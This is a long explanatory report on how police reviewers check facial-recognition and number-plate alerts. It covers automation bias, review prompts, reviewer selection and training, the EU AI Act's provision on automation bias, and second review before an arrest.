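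Accepting nearly every alert from accurate software would be reasonable only if a wrong stop did little harm, and the harm depends largely on how officers make the stop. A wrong stop can be a brief conversation, but Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped after a false alert in February 2024, told the BBC that the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive". Officers at the London trials had a better script, which was to tell the person that an alert had occurred and ask for a name to check whether the alert was accurate. An officer who begins that way is still testing the match and can still override it.

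The hold control could also recover some of the 30 lost wanted people, because reviewers would have been unsure about many of them and could take a closer look at the face. Reviewers can then keep the reject button for clear differences.

### What to confirm after a number-plate alert

Officers can catch a misread plate only by reading the plate themselves. The US appeals court judgment *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) concerns Denise Green, a driver whose plate a police camera misread one night in 2009. The software mistook a 3 for a 7 and matched the result to a stolen vehicle. The officers in the camera car could not make out the plate in the photograph, so they radioed the software's reading to a dispatcher, who confirmed that police were looking for a vehicle with that plate number. The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

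A sergeant who had heard the radio messages pulled up behind a woman at a red light and did not read her whole plate, assuming that the officers in the camera car had checked it. The dispatcher had confirmed only that the wanted number was on the system, which was never in doubt. Officers held the woman at gunpoint and handcuffed her before they discovered the mistake. The court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

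An officer should first read every character on the vehicle's plate and compare it with the alert, which would have ended this case at the traffic light. The officer should next check the make, type and colour, because a mismatch can quickly reveal a misread or cloned plate. The third check is whether the record is current, since an owner may have recovered a stolen car weeks ago. The driver's identity comes last, because an officer usually has to stop the car to establish it, and a misread plate is no reason to stop a car.

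## Prompts that make reviewers check before they decide

A review prompt is a question or step that a reviewer must complete before or while deciding. It gives some structure to face comparison, which has no obvious steps. An officer can check a number plate one character at a time, but a reviewer can glance at two faces, notice a general likeness and press "match".

Some prompts are warnings, such as "this is a lead, not an identification", which inform reviewers about the software but rely on them to act on the information. Others require a step, such as recording a judgment before the score appears, waiting for a set time, or comparing named features like the ears and jaw. These steps change the order or pace of the work, so they can affect even a reviewer who is not thinking about bias. A third kind is a question that directs attention to contrary evidence, such as "what differs between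 these faces?" A reviewer who has half decided that two faces match tends to notice similarities instead, and lookalikes share many of them.

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for steps that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" slow down a doctor who may have settled on a diagnosis too soon. It draws on the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. According to the theory, they mostly use the fast one because it takes less effort and usually works, which is also true of following accurate software.

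### Warnings

The evidence that warnings help people compare faces is poor. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed volunteers labels that were right on 60% of face pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. According to Hua and colleagues, people did better with a correct label and worse with a wrong one, even when they were told to ignore the labels.

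Police officers are sometimes told to ignore similarity scores. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested this instruction on a copy of the Italian police system, which always returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage beside each. Their 180 untrained volunteers studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in lists of 50. Half the lists did not contain it. The volunteers could display the face again beside any candidate. One group saw no percentages, another saw them, and a third saw them with an instruction to ignore them.

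The instruction did not significantly improve accuracy. When candidates appeared one at a time, people who saw no percentages wrongly chose somebody from 24% of the lists that did not contain the face they were looking for. The figure was 44% for people who saw percentages and 52% for those who also had the instruction. When several faces appeared in a grid, the figures for the same three conditions were 31%, 30% and 22%. Each figure comes from only 20 people, and the differences could be due to chance.

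The instruction did make people check more when they saw one face at a time. They made about 47 side-by-side comparisons over ten lists, against 27 in the other groups, but were no more accurate. Across the whole experiment, people who made more comparisons did slightly worse, perhaps because unsure people check more.

Telling people how accurate the software is may not help much either. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 university volunteers the same software, described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was actually right on about 93% of face pairs. On the pairs it got wrong, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the descriptions, though there were only 14 such pairs.

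A warning is therefore a weak way to protect the comparison itself. "This is a lead, not an identification" is more useful on the report to the investigating officer, who can act on it by looking for other evidence before making an arrest.

### Steps that delay the software's answer

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing used meals instead of faces. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

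In some conditions, people saw the AI's advice at once. In others, they had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time if they saw its advice at once, compared with 48% in the delayed conditions. They found the right ingredient on those plates 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% with delayed advice. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the delays removed only part of the harm. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show which is best.

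People rated the designs with delays as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the complete answer, including the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly.

Steps that make people check before they decide do not always work in other fields. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three such steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

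Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest tests with faces, three experiments reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. The software was right on 92.5% of face pairs. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the software's answer and did so on 27% of pairs. They followed the answer more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. In another, 77 people always saw the answer and could also ask for a similarity score. Neither arrangement made people more accurate overall than showing them everything at once.

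In the last experiment, 86 people first judged each pair of faces themselves, then saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. The table compares the share of answers they got wrong this way with the share they got wrong when the software's answer appeared with the faces.

| Error | Answer shown with the faces | Own answer first, software's answer only if different |
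|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer from the software | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed a wrong answer after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the software, so never saw its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The totals do not differ to a statistically significant degree, but on the pairs the software got wrong, people did significantly worse when they answered first. They ended up agreeing with the error on about 38% of those pairs, compared with 28% when they saw the software's answer from the start.

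The mistakes that matter most to the police are those that people and the software both make. A false match pairs two strangers whom the software rates as similar, and people often find them similar too. If a reviewer accepts a false match, a prompt that appears only when the reviewer disagrees with the software won't appear, so the prompt needs to appear when the reviewer agrees as well.

The pictures also need to stay on the screen. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the pictures disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, so people whose guess the software contradicted could not look again before giving their final answer. This may help explain why so many switched to wrong answers.

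A compulsory wait is easy to add, but it doesn't make reviewers look at the pictures. It would take little staff time for retrospective searches. At the volume British forces reached in the year to March 2026, a 30-second wait on every search that returned a possible match would take about 1,800 hours a year, just over one full-time job across all forces combined. On a live alert, though, the person flagged would walk about 40 metres in those 30 seconds.

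### Questions that look for differences

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, compared different questions in a writing task. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts to review, and planted errors in three of the five. Some people first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step were different, some answered both sets, and some answered neither.

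People asked about the assumptions wrongly accepted faulty work least often, and those asked "what if" questions did so most often. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions questions were associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions. Their conclusion that the assumptions questions work best is therefore shaky. The questions did not measurably add to mental workload. People found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a force shouldn't choose its prompts by asking reviewers which ones they like.

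Ghosh and colleagues also say that people in the meal experiment had to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the experiment's designs included that question. None of the face experiments tested "what differs between these faces?" either, so the case for asking it rests on reasoning. That reasoning is strong for faces, because one clear difference that age, angle and lighting cannot explain rules out a match, whereas many similarities can't prove one.

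The question should also be easy to answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. For example, reviewers can compare ears more easily if the screen enlarges the same ear in both pictures than if they have to find it themselves.

### Linear Sequential Unmasking—Expanded

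Forensic scientists have a procedure that controls what an examiner sees and when. In its original form, Linear Sequential Unmasking, the examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records its features before seeing anything from the suspect. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far the examiner may revise that first analysis and requires a record of any change.

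The procedure guards against circular reasoning, in which an examiner finds details in a smudged mark because the suspect's print has them. The FBI made this mistake when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect, partly because official investigators had criticised the circular reasoning.

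The expanded version covers everything the examiner might learn about a case. The examiner sees only what the task needs and starts with the evidence itself. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives three criteria for ordering the rest, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information coming first.

For a face search, the system would withhold each candidate's name, criminal record and any other evidence against them. It would show the candidates only after the reviewer had described the probe image, and the score only after the reviewer had given a first answer. It would record the description, the first answer and every later change.

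Describing the probe image first probably protects less in a face search than in a comparison with a single suspect. The software picks candidates that resemble the probe, so a description such as "narrow face, heavy brow" may fit all of them. The reviewer should therefore record fine details, such as the shape of an earlobe or the position of a mole.

### A review screen from start to finish

This design for a retrospective search combines those rules with the short, shuffled candidate list described earlier.

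| Step | What is on the screen | Exact prompt | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe image alone | "Which features can you see clearly: ears, eyes, nose, mouth, jaw, hairline, scars or marks? Describe anything distinctive." | The description, locked before the candidates appear |
| 2 | Each of ten candidates in turn beside the probe, with the date of the photograph | "Is this the same person? Yes / No / Cannot tell" | An answer for every face, and the time taken |
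| 3 | The probe and all ten candidates | "Who is the person in the probe image? Choose a face, 'None of these' or 'Cannot tell'. Are you guessing, fairly sure or certain?" | The first answer and the reviewer's confidence |
| 4 | The chosen face beside the probe, or the closest face if the reviewer chose nobody | "What differs between these faces? Mark each difference on both pictures. Could age, angle, lighting or expression explain it? Keep or change your answer." | The marks, the explanations and the second answer |
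| 5 | The same pictures, now with the software's ranks and scores | "Keep or change your answer. If you change it, what do you now see in the pictures?" | The final answer and the reason for any change |
| 6 | The report to the investigating officer | "This is a lead, not an identification. Look for other evidence before making an arrest." | Who opened the report, and when |

Suppose the list contains the robber's brother but not the robber. At step 1 the operator notes that the robber's left earlobe hangs free. At step 3 the operator picks the brother and answers "fairly sure", but at step 4 marks the ears and sees that the brother's lobe joins his cheek. Age and lighting cannot explain the difference, so the operator changes the answer to "None of these". The screen then shows that the software ranked the brother first, 0.14 above the threshold. To switch back, the operator must give a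 reason that is visible in the pictures, so the high score does not count.

Step 3 shows the faces together partly because of the Italian experiment. On lists without the right face, Naser and colleagues recorded wrong choices 28% of the time with a grid and about 40% with one face at a time, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Step 4 applies to every answer, so that "None of these" takes as much work as a match. At step 5 the screen gives the distance from the threshold instead of a bare verdict, because bare verdicts made the volunteers tested by Mueller and colleagues lean towards "match".

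If steps 1, 4 and 5 add two minutes to each search, the Metropolitan Police would need about 1,000 extra hours a year at its 2023–24 search volume, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. A live alert leaves no time for the full sequence, but the operator could still answer "what differs?" while a hold keeps officers from approaching.

### Habit, copied reasons and overcorrection

A reviewer who has completed this screen a thousand times may mark a difference anywhere, blame the lighting and move on. The experiments were too short to show how quickly that habit forms. The meal experiment took people 15 minutes on average, the one by Hua and colleagues about 22 minutes, and the one on writing about an hour, while a police reviewer may use the same screen for years. The recorded times would reveal the worst cases, such as ten comparisons in 12 seconds, but a reviewer can also stare at a screen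 without checking anything. Asking about differences for only one face, rather than all ten, gives reviewers less reason to rush.

Copied reasons are hard to spot because each one looks sensible by itself. "Nose, eyes and face shape consistent" is true of almost any two faces the software has matched. The analyst in the Detroit case found several consistent features before selecting Williams's photograph, and so would have given plausible reasons if a form had asked for them. Marks on the photographs are harder to copy than written reasons because they have to fall on real features of that particular pair.

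Prompts can also make reviewers reject true matches. Any two photographs of the same person differ somewhere, so a nervous reviewer who is asked what differs will always find something. Step 4 therefore also has reviewers consider whether age, angle, lighting or expression could explain the difference.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the delays in the meal experiment reduced reliance on correct advice as well as on wrong advice. The published averages allow a rough estimate of both effects. When the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67% with a delay. When it was wrong, the delay raised their success from 8% to 27%. Because the AI was right on three plates in four, the losses and gains nearly cancelled out, and overall success was 56% without a delay and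 57% with one. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, delays would lose about five correct answers for each wrong one they prevented.

Face matching may not follow that pattern. In the experiment where people answered first, they rejected the software's correct answers less often than when they saw its answers straight away. But the estimate shows why a force with accurate software should count the true matches that reviewers reject because of its prompts, as well as the false ones the prompts help them catch. The force might accept losing five true matches for each false one caught before an arrest, but not in a search for a missing child.

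### What the EU AI Act requires on automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires suppliers only to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The mention of automation bias dates from the European Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, and wanted safe design and training to overcome this. The final recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, omit this warning.

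The Act requires only awareness of the risk of bias, so a supplier could argue that a sentence on the screen is enough. Such a sentence is only a warning, though, and warnings have done little to help people compare faces. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk directly instead.

They also argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias on the supplier alone. The supplier controls the screen layout, but the bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes that arise inside the police force. For example, a force might praise its reviewers for the number of matches they find, and the supplier cannot prevent this. Article 26(2) requires the force to assign the review to people with the necessary skills, but not to make them aware of the bias.

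The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that bias changed a decision, a regulator needs to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many uses of AI nobody can establish that. Face searches are more promising because fingerprints or an alibi may later settle who the person was. A screen that records the reviewer's answer before showing the score also provides evidence of what the reviewer thought without the score's influence.

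The provision may also push suppliers towards overcorrection. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. A supplier that fears a penalty therefore has a reason to make reviewers doubt the software, but Article 14(4)(b) gives it no similar reason to stop them from rejecting true matches. Extra warnings and steps would look like compliance even if they only made reviewers more likely to answer "different".

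The harmonised standards are technical specifications that will help suppliers comply with the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to the latest research on automation bias. For face searches, a standard could require suppliers to test their prompts on reviewers and publish the share of false matches that reviewers catch and the share of true matches that they reject, with and without the prompts.

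## Choosing and training reviewers

Reviewers using the same screen can have very different error rates, so a force also has to decide who reviews matches and what to teach them. A course can try to make reviewers better at telling faces apart or less inclined to accept whatever the software returns, and it can succeed at one but fail at the other. A reviewer who has learned to compare ears may still accept a weaker resemblance whenever the software reports a match, and learning to distrust the software may not help a reviewer tell two brothers apart.

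The two aims also need different tests. A test of skill at comparing faces has trainees judge pairs of faces without help before and after the course. A test of automation bias has them judge some pairs while seeing a wrong answer from the software, and similar pairs without one. The difference between the two results measures the bias. The studies of professional courses have measured only skill.

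### What professional courses achieve

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 courses for staff at police, passport, border and intelligence agencies. Most lasted one day. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two gave any error rates.

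The researchers then tested four of the courses against control groups, most of whom took unrelated training such as a course on conflict resolution.

| Course | Who took it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian agency, with seven years in the job on average | None on any of three tests |
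| Three days in person | 32 officers and civilian staff of a UK police service | A small gain with good photographs, none on a test resembling casework |

Each pair in the casework test had a clear photograph, such as a mugshot, and a poorer one, such as a CCTV still. After three days of training, the police trainees were right on 72% of pairs and the students in the control group on 71%. With only 32 trainees, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but the results were 12 times more likely if the course had no effect on casework scores than if it had one. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor pictures may not contain enough detail for a close comparison of features to help.

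Of the half-day trainees, 93% believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the controls. A force therefore can't tell from feedback forms whether a course has improved accuracy. The force may even be worse off, because a reviewer who has gained confidence but no skill will send wrong names to the investigating officer with more assurance.

### Ears, scars and moles

Better results have come from teaching people which features to look at. When forensic examiners rated the similarity of 11 features in pairs of faces, their ratings of ears and of marks such as scars, moles and freckles best predicted whether the pair showed the same person. Novices undervalued both. A course that taught novices to compare these features raised their accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage over novices, according to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic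 feature training*.

That gain is modest, but it could matter as much as removing automation bias. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people accepted 25% of false matches labelled "same person" and 19% of those without a label. If training made people who saw that label six percentage points more accurate without changing their tendency to answer "same", they would accept about 19%. If training also removed the label's effect, they would accept about 13%.

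This assumes that the gain is equal for true and false matches, which is doubtful. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, people who rated each facial feature before answering did better on pairs showing the same person but no better on pairs showing different people. A course with that effect would help police find more offenders but wouldn't reduce how often they misidentify lookalikes, so a force should measure accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair when it evaluates its training.

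Reviewers should also practise on the kind of images they will see at work. People's scores on different face-matching tests correlate only weakly, and *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* concludes that training probably improves ability only in very specific ways. Practising on passport photographs may therefore be of little help with a probe image from a camera above a shop door.

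### Why experience teaches little

Passport staff who check candidate lists every day did no better than untrained people in the study by White and colleagues. Several other studies have compared reviewers' accuracy with their length of service, and according to Towler and colleagues, none found that accuracy improved with time.

The likely reason is that reviewers seldom find out when they are wrong. If an operator answers "none of these" and the robber was on the list, the case stays unsolved and nobody tells the operator. If the operator picks the robber's brother, the operator may next hear that police have arrested him, which sounds like success. Only evidence such as an alibi or a fingerprint will expose the mistake, and by then the operator may have reviewed hundreds of other lists.

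Forensic examiners work with senior colleagues who comment on their decisions, which may explain part of their skill. Towler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which weaker performers worked alongside stronger ones and did better on later tests. A police force can give reviewers similar feedback using old searches where other evidence has since established the person's identity. The reviewer judges the original candidate list, learns the answer immediately and discusses any mistakes with a colleague.

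### Examiners, super-recognisers and untrained people

A force can also look for people who are already good at the task. Forensic facial examiners compare faces slowly, one feature at a time, and write reports for courts. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability and often no training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared both groups with untrained people on lists of eight passport photographs and on a professional proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs.

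| Group | Candidate lists answered correctly | Score on the proficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 46% | 76% |
| Forensic examiners | 69% | 91% |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 88% |
| Algorithms | – | 88% |
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | – | 97% |

The proficiency score is roughly the chance that someone rates a random pair of images of the same person as more alike than a random pair of images of different people, so guessing would score 50%. The differences between examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms were not statistically significant. The untrained group included 65 Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

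Examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognisers took about three minutes per pair. If examiners spent 26 minutes on one face from each of the Metropolitan Police's 31,078 searches in 2023–24, the force would need about nine of them working full-time. Forces with fewer specialists would have to reserve them for faces that could lead to an arrest.

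Super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person", and nearly a third of their errors were confident declarations that two strangers were the same person. Examiners made no such errors, and they answered "inconclusive" on 9% of the pairs, against 0.3% for super-recognisers. The exact proportions are uncertain because only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers cluster at the confident end of the scale. In the 2023 study, police super-recognisers leaned towards "same" more strongly than those from the general public.

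Towler and colleagues nevertheless recommend super-recognisers for reviewing search results, because they work fast, rarely miss the right person, and make mistakes that further investigation can often eliminate. That is reasonable advice for a force whose officers investigate further, but where a match tends to lead straight to an arrest, the examiners' caution matters more than super-recognisers' speed. Nobody yet knows whether training can make super-recognisers more cautious.

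The averages also hide large differences within each group. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes an earlier test of examiners, other professional reviewers, super-recognisers and students. In every group, individual scores ranged from no better than guessing to perfect. The same article describes the case of Steve Talley, whom US police held for almost two months over bank robberies he had not committed. An FBI facial examiner had supported the identification.

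Comparisons with students may also overstate the specialists' skill. *Solving the Border Control Problem* cites a study in which examiners beat students on all three tests but beat colleagues with no face-matching duties on only one. The students may simply have tried less hard.

### Selecting by test

The New South Wales Police Force in Australia invited about 17,000 staff to take three online face tests, and 1,670 finished all of them. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing people from the results. A lenient rule accepted anyone whose average score was at least 1.7 standard deviations above the public's, while a strict rule required that margin on every test.

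Thirty-eight people who had met the lenient rule came in for further testing and answered 65% of candidate lists correctly on average. The 11 of them who had also met the strict rule averaged 73%. The spread of scores matters more than the averages. About two-thirds of the lenient group would be expected to score between 52% and 79%, so its weakest members were hardly better than students. The same range for the strict group is 67% to 79%.

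When the researchers retested the 38, twelve fell below the original standard on both memory and matching. On any test, some people score well partly by luck and tend to do worse the next time. Several tests on different days guard against this. A reviewer who has both pictures on the screen does not need to remember a face, so a force choosing people for that job should give most weight to the matching tests.

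Selecting reviewers for ability appears to improve matching several times as much as training them. The strict group did 28% better than the comparison groups on matching tests, while the course on ears and marks produced a 6% improvement. But such people are scarce. Only 15 of about 17,000 staff invited to take the tests met the strict rule, and at that rate a force of 3,000 would find two or three. To staff a unit around the clock, the force would have to persuade many more people to take the tests, or accept less exceptional reviewers and train them.

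### Trust in the software

Someone who compares faces well may still use the software's answers poorly. In a 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, 160 volunteers judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with software that was right 95% of the time. With the software, the median improvement was 10 percentage points among the 130 people who had said beforehand that they trusted it, and about six among the 30 who had not. People who trusted the software more than themselves also tended to improve more.

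But those who trusted the software caught fewer of its errors. The software got two pairs wrong in each set. Both groups judged about 78% of those pairs correctly without seeing its answer. When they saw its wrong answer, accuracy fell to 53% among those who trusted it and 67% among those who did not. The 67% figure comes from only 30 people who saw two errors each, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller.

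Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best recruits would be skilled at matching faces and willing to trust the software. That seems sensible for a passport gate, where the software answers "same" or "different" and is nearly always right, but it suits police searches less well. A police reviewer sees only the faces the software has put forward, and checks them mainly to find the wrong ones. Choosing reviewers for their trust in the software would favour people who accept more wrong matches.

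Self-confidence is no better a guide. Volunteers' confidence before the test had almost no relation to how accurately they judged the faces when working on their own, so a police force can't rely on staff's own claims to be good with faces.

Overall accuracy can mislead as well. Thirty-seven volunteers scored exactly 95% with the software's help. Eight of them accepted every answer it gave, including both errors, while another eight caught both errors but rejected two correct answers. A selection test should therefore include wrong answers from the software and report separately how many of them the candidate caught and how many correct answers the candidate rejected. Fifteen people made no mistakes, so some people can catch the software's errors without rejecting its correct answers, at least on a fairly easy test.

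### A course with a pass mark

The evidence supports some parts of a course much better than others.

| Part | What the trainee does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| How the software fails | Sorts probe images into usable and unusable, and works out how many strangers a large gallery will return | Needed for refusing bad searches, but no evidence that it improves comparison |
| Comparison practice with answers | Compares ears and marks in the force's own kinds of picture, and learns the answer after each pair | The 6% gain from training on ears and marks, and some evidence for feedback |
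| Cases in which the software is wrong | Judges faces with its answer in view, then sees which errors he or she accepted | Plausible but untested |
| Use of "none of these" | Reviews lists, half of which lack the right person | Plausible but untested |
| Pass mark and retesting | Takes a long test before starting work and a new one every year | Strong evidence that ability varies and that one good score may not last |

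Showing trainees the software's mistakes could backfire by increasing their trust in it. Carragher and colleagues first showed volunteers three examples, two in which the software was right and one in which it was wrong. Afterwards 79% said they would rather work with the software than with a person, compared with about half in an earlier experiment without examples. The examples may have increased trust by showing that the software could solve difficult pairs, but public attitudes could also have changed in the roughly 18 months between the experiments.

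The opposite problem is a course that shows the software making so many errors that trainees learn to ignore it. The volunteers tested by Carragher and Hancock more or less ignored the software when it was right only about half the time. A sensible compromise is to concentrate the errors in one exercise, tell trainees that real errors are much rarer, and have them explain what in the pictures should have revealed each error. The exercise can use the same review prompts as the live system, so that trainees practise the steps they will follow at work.

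The pass mark needs to set both the share of false matches a trainee must reject and the share of true matches they must accept, because anyone can reject every false match by rejecting everything. Neither share can be close to 100% on realistic lists, since even the strictly selected Australian officers got about a quarter of those lists wrong.

The test also has to be long. Suppose the force wants reviewers who catch at least 85% of false matches, and a trainee catches 75% on average. On a test with 20 false matches, that trainee has a 23% chance of passing by luck. With 100 false matches, the chance is about 1%. A hundred comparisons at a minute each take less than two hours, which is a short time to spend testing someone who may do the job for years.

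Forensic laboratories already accept regular testing. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* notes that accreditation to the international laboratory standard requires proficiency tests, but these measure the organisation's performance. A police force would need results for each reviewer, and new faces in every test so that reviewers cannot learn the answers.

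The force can test its own course the way the researchers did. It tests all the recruits, trains half of them, then tests everybody again before training the rest. If the trained half has improved no more than the others, the course needs changing, even if the trainees liked it.

### What police actually have to learn

For years, many American investigators needed no training to run face searches. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside face search services. All seven started without a training requirement, and staff ran about 60,000 searches while none was in place. At the FBI, only ten of the 196 people with access to one service had completed training. FBI officials had told the bureau's own oversight staff that training was compulsory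 for certain users, but in practice the bureau only recommended it.

The agencies have since acted on the GAO's recommendations about training. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. By June 2024, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement was checking that only trained staff could open an account with its search service. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and introduced a required online course for staff who plan to use any other service.

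It is unclear whether this has made reviewers more accurate. The FBI's training must follow the guidelines of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an expert body that includes federal agencies. Towler and colleagues found that short courses that followed those guidelines did not improve accuracy. The bureau can now show that its users have attended a course, which is an improvement, but attendance is not evidence that they can reject a lookalike.

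These policies cover only federal staff. Local police may face pressure from the courts to provide training. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the Reno, Nevada, police department's liability for a wrongful arrest depends on training.

No UK statute sets an accuracy standard for reviewers, and the College of Policing guidance on live cameras does not cover the operator who works through a candidate list. Some forces reserve that work for trained operators, but inspectors have found gaps in training. The statutory code that the Home Office promised in November could require a pass mark, which is supported by much stronger evidence than a minimum number of classroom hours.

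### Averaging the reviewer's judgement with the software's

The reviewer can also compare the faces independently of the software, instead of checking its results as in the arrangements discussed so far. The reviewer rates each pair on a scale from "sure they are different" to "sure they are the same", without seeing the software's similarity score. The system then converts that score to the same scale and averages the two ratings.

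In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) had 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, rate 84 pairs of faces, then averaged each person's ratings with the software's scores. The software alone reached 94.7% on the same kind of score as in the proficiency test, and averaging raised the mean to 96.2%. This gain is notable because people who see the software's answer and then decide for themselves usually end up less accurate than the software.

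About a quarter of the pairings, in which a person's judgments were averaged with the software's, did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 87.4%. Averaging helped when the person and the software were about equally accurate. A person could score up to 9.2 points lower than the software and still improve the result, but most of those further behind made it worse. When the researchers used averaging only for people within that range and the software alone in place of the others, the mean score rose to 96.9%.

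That last figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same test to choose the cut-off and to measure the benefit. A force would have to estimate each reviewer's ability beforehand from a different test, with more room for error. In a second set of data, the best cut-off was about twice as wide.

Adding a less accurate judge can help because people and software make different mistakes, and averaging their judgments cancels some of them. In the 2023 proficiency test, the pairs of strangers who looked least alike to people tended to get higher similarity scores from the algorithms, though the test had only seven pairs of strangers. But Edakoth and colleagues found that people accepted more of the false matches that current software scored highest. If people and software both rate the same strangers as alike, the average will also be wrong.

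The algorithms that Phillips and colleagues used are also old, dating from 2015 and about 2017. Current software is so accurate on good photographs that few people may come close enough to its accuracy to improve its results. More people might be able to help with poor stills, which are also harder for the software, but nobody has shown this on police searches.

Averaging the operator's rating with the software's score is also a problem for candidate lists, because every face on them already has a high score. Suppose the robber's brother is on the list, and the operator rules him out because his earlobes differ from the robber's, rating the pair −3 on a scale from −3 to +3. If the software's score converts to +3, the average is 0, or "inconclusive", even though the earlobes show that he is not the robber. The average should therefore never overturn a rejection based on a clear difference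 that age, angle and lighting cannot explain.

It could still serve as an extra check, so that a face goes forward only if the reviewer accepts it and the average is high enough. The review screen described earlier already records the reviewer's answer and confidence before showing the score. A force could calculate the averages from those records and compare them with solved cases before changing its procedures.

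## Second review and corroboration before an arrest

Even a reviewer who has passed a demanding test will accept some false matches, so some forces have a second person check each match before anyone acts on it. The second person can catch a careless or biased decision, but may not be able to tell the offender from a stranger who looks very like him. To tell them apart, the investigating officer needs corroboration, meaning evidence that does not come from comparing faces.

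### What a second reviewer adds

In blind verification, a colleague compares the faces without knowing what the operator decided. Suppose each of them, working alone, accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the colleague instead sees the operator's answer and agrees with it 95% of the time, both accept 19% (0.2 × 0.95), almost as many as the operator accepts alone.

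Blind reviewers still make some of the same mistakes, because some faces are hard for everyone. Suppose four in five false matches are easy, and each reviewer accepts 5% of those. The rest are near-doubles, and each reviewer accepts 80% of them. Each reviewer still accepts 20% on average, but both now accept 13% (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²). The general rule for blind reviewers of equal ability is:

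share that both accept = (average acceptance rate)² + variance of that rate from face to face

Here the square is 0.04 and the variance 0.09.

| Arrangement | False matches that both accept | Operator's errors that the colleague catches |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, unrelated mistakes | 4% | 80% |
| Blind, with some near-doubles | 13% | 35% |
| Colleague sees the answer and agrees 95% of the time | 19% | 5% |

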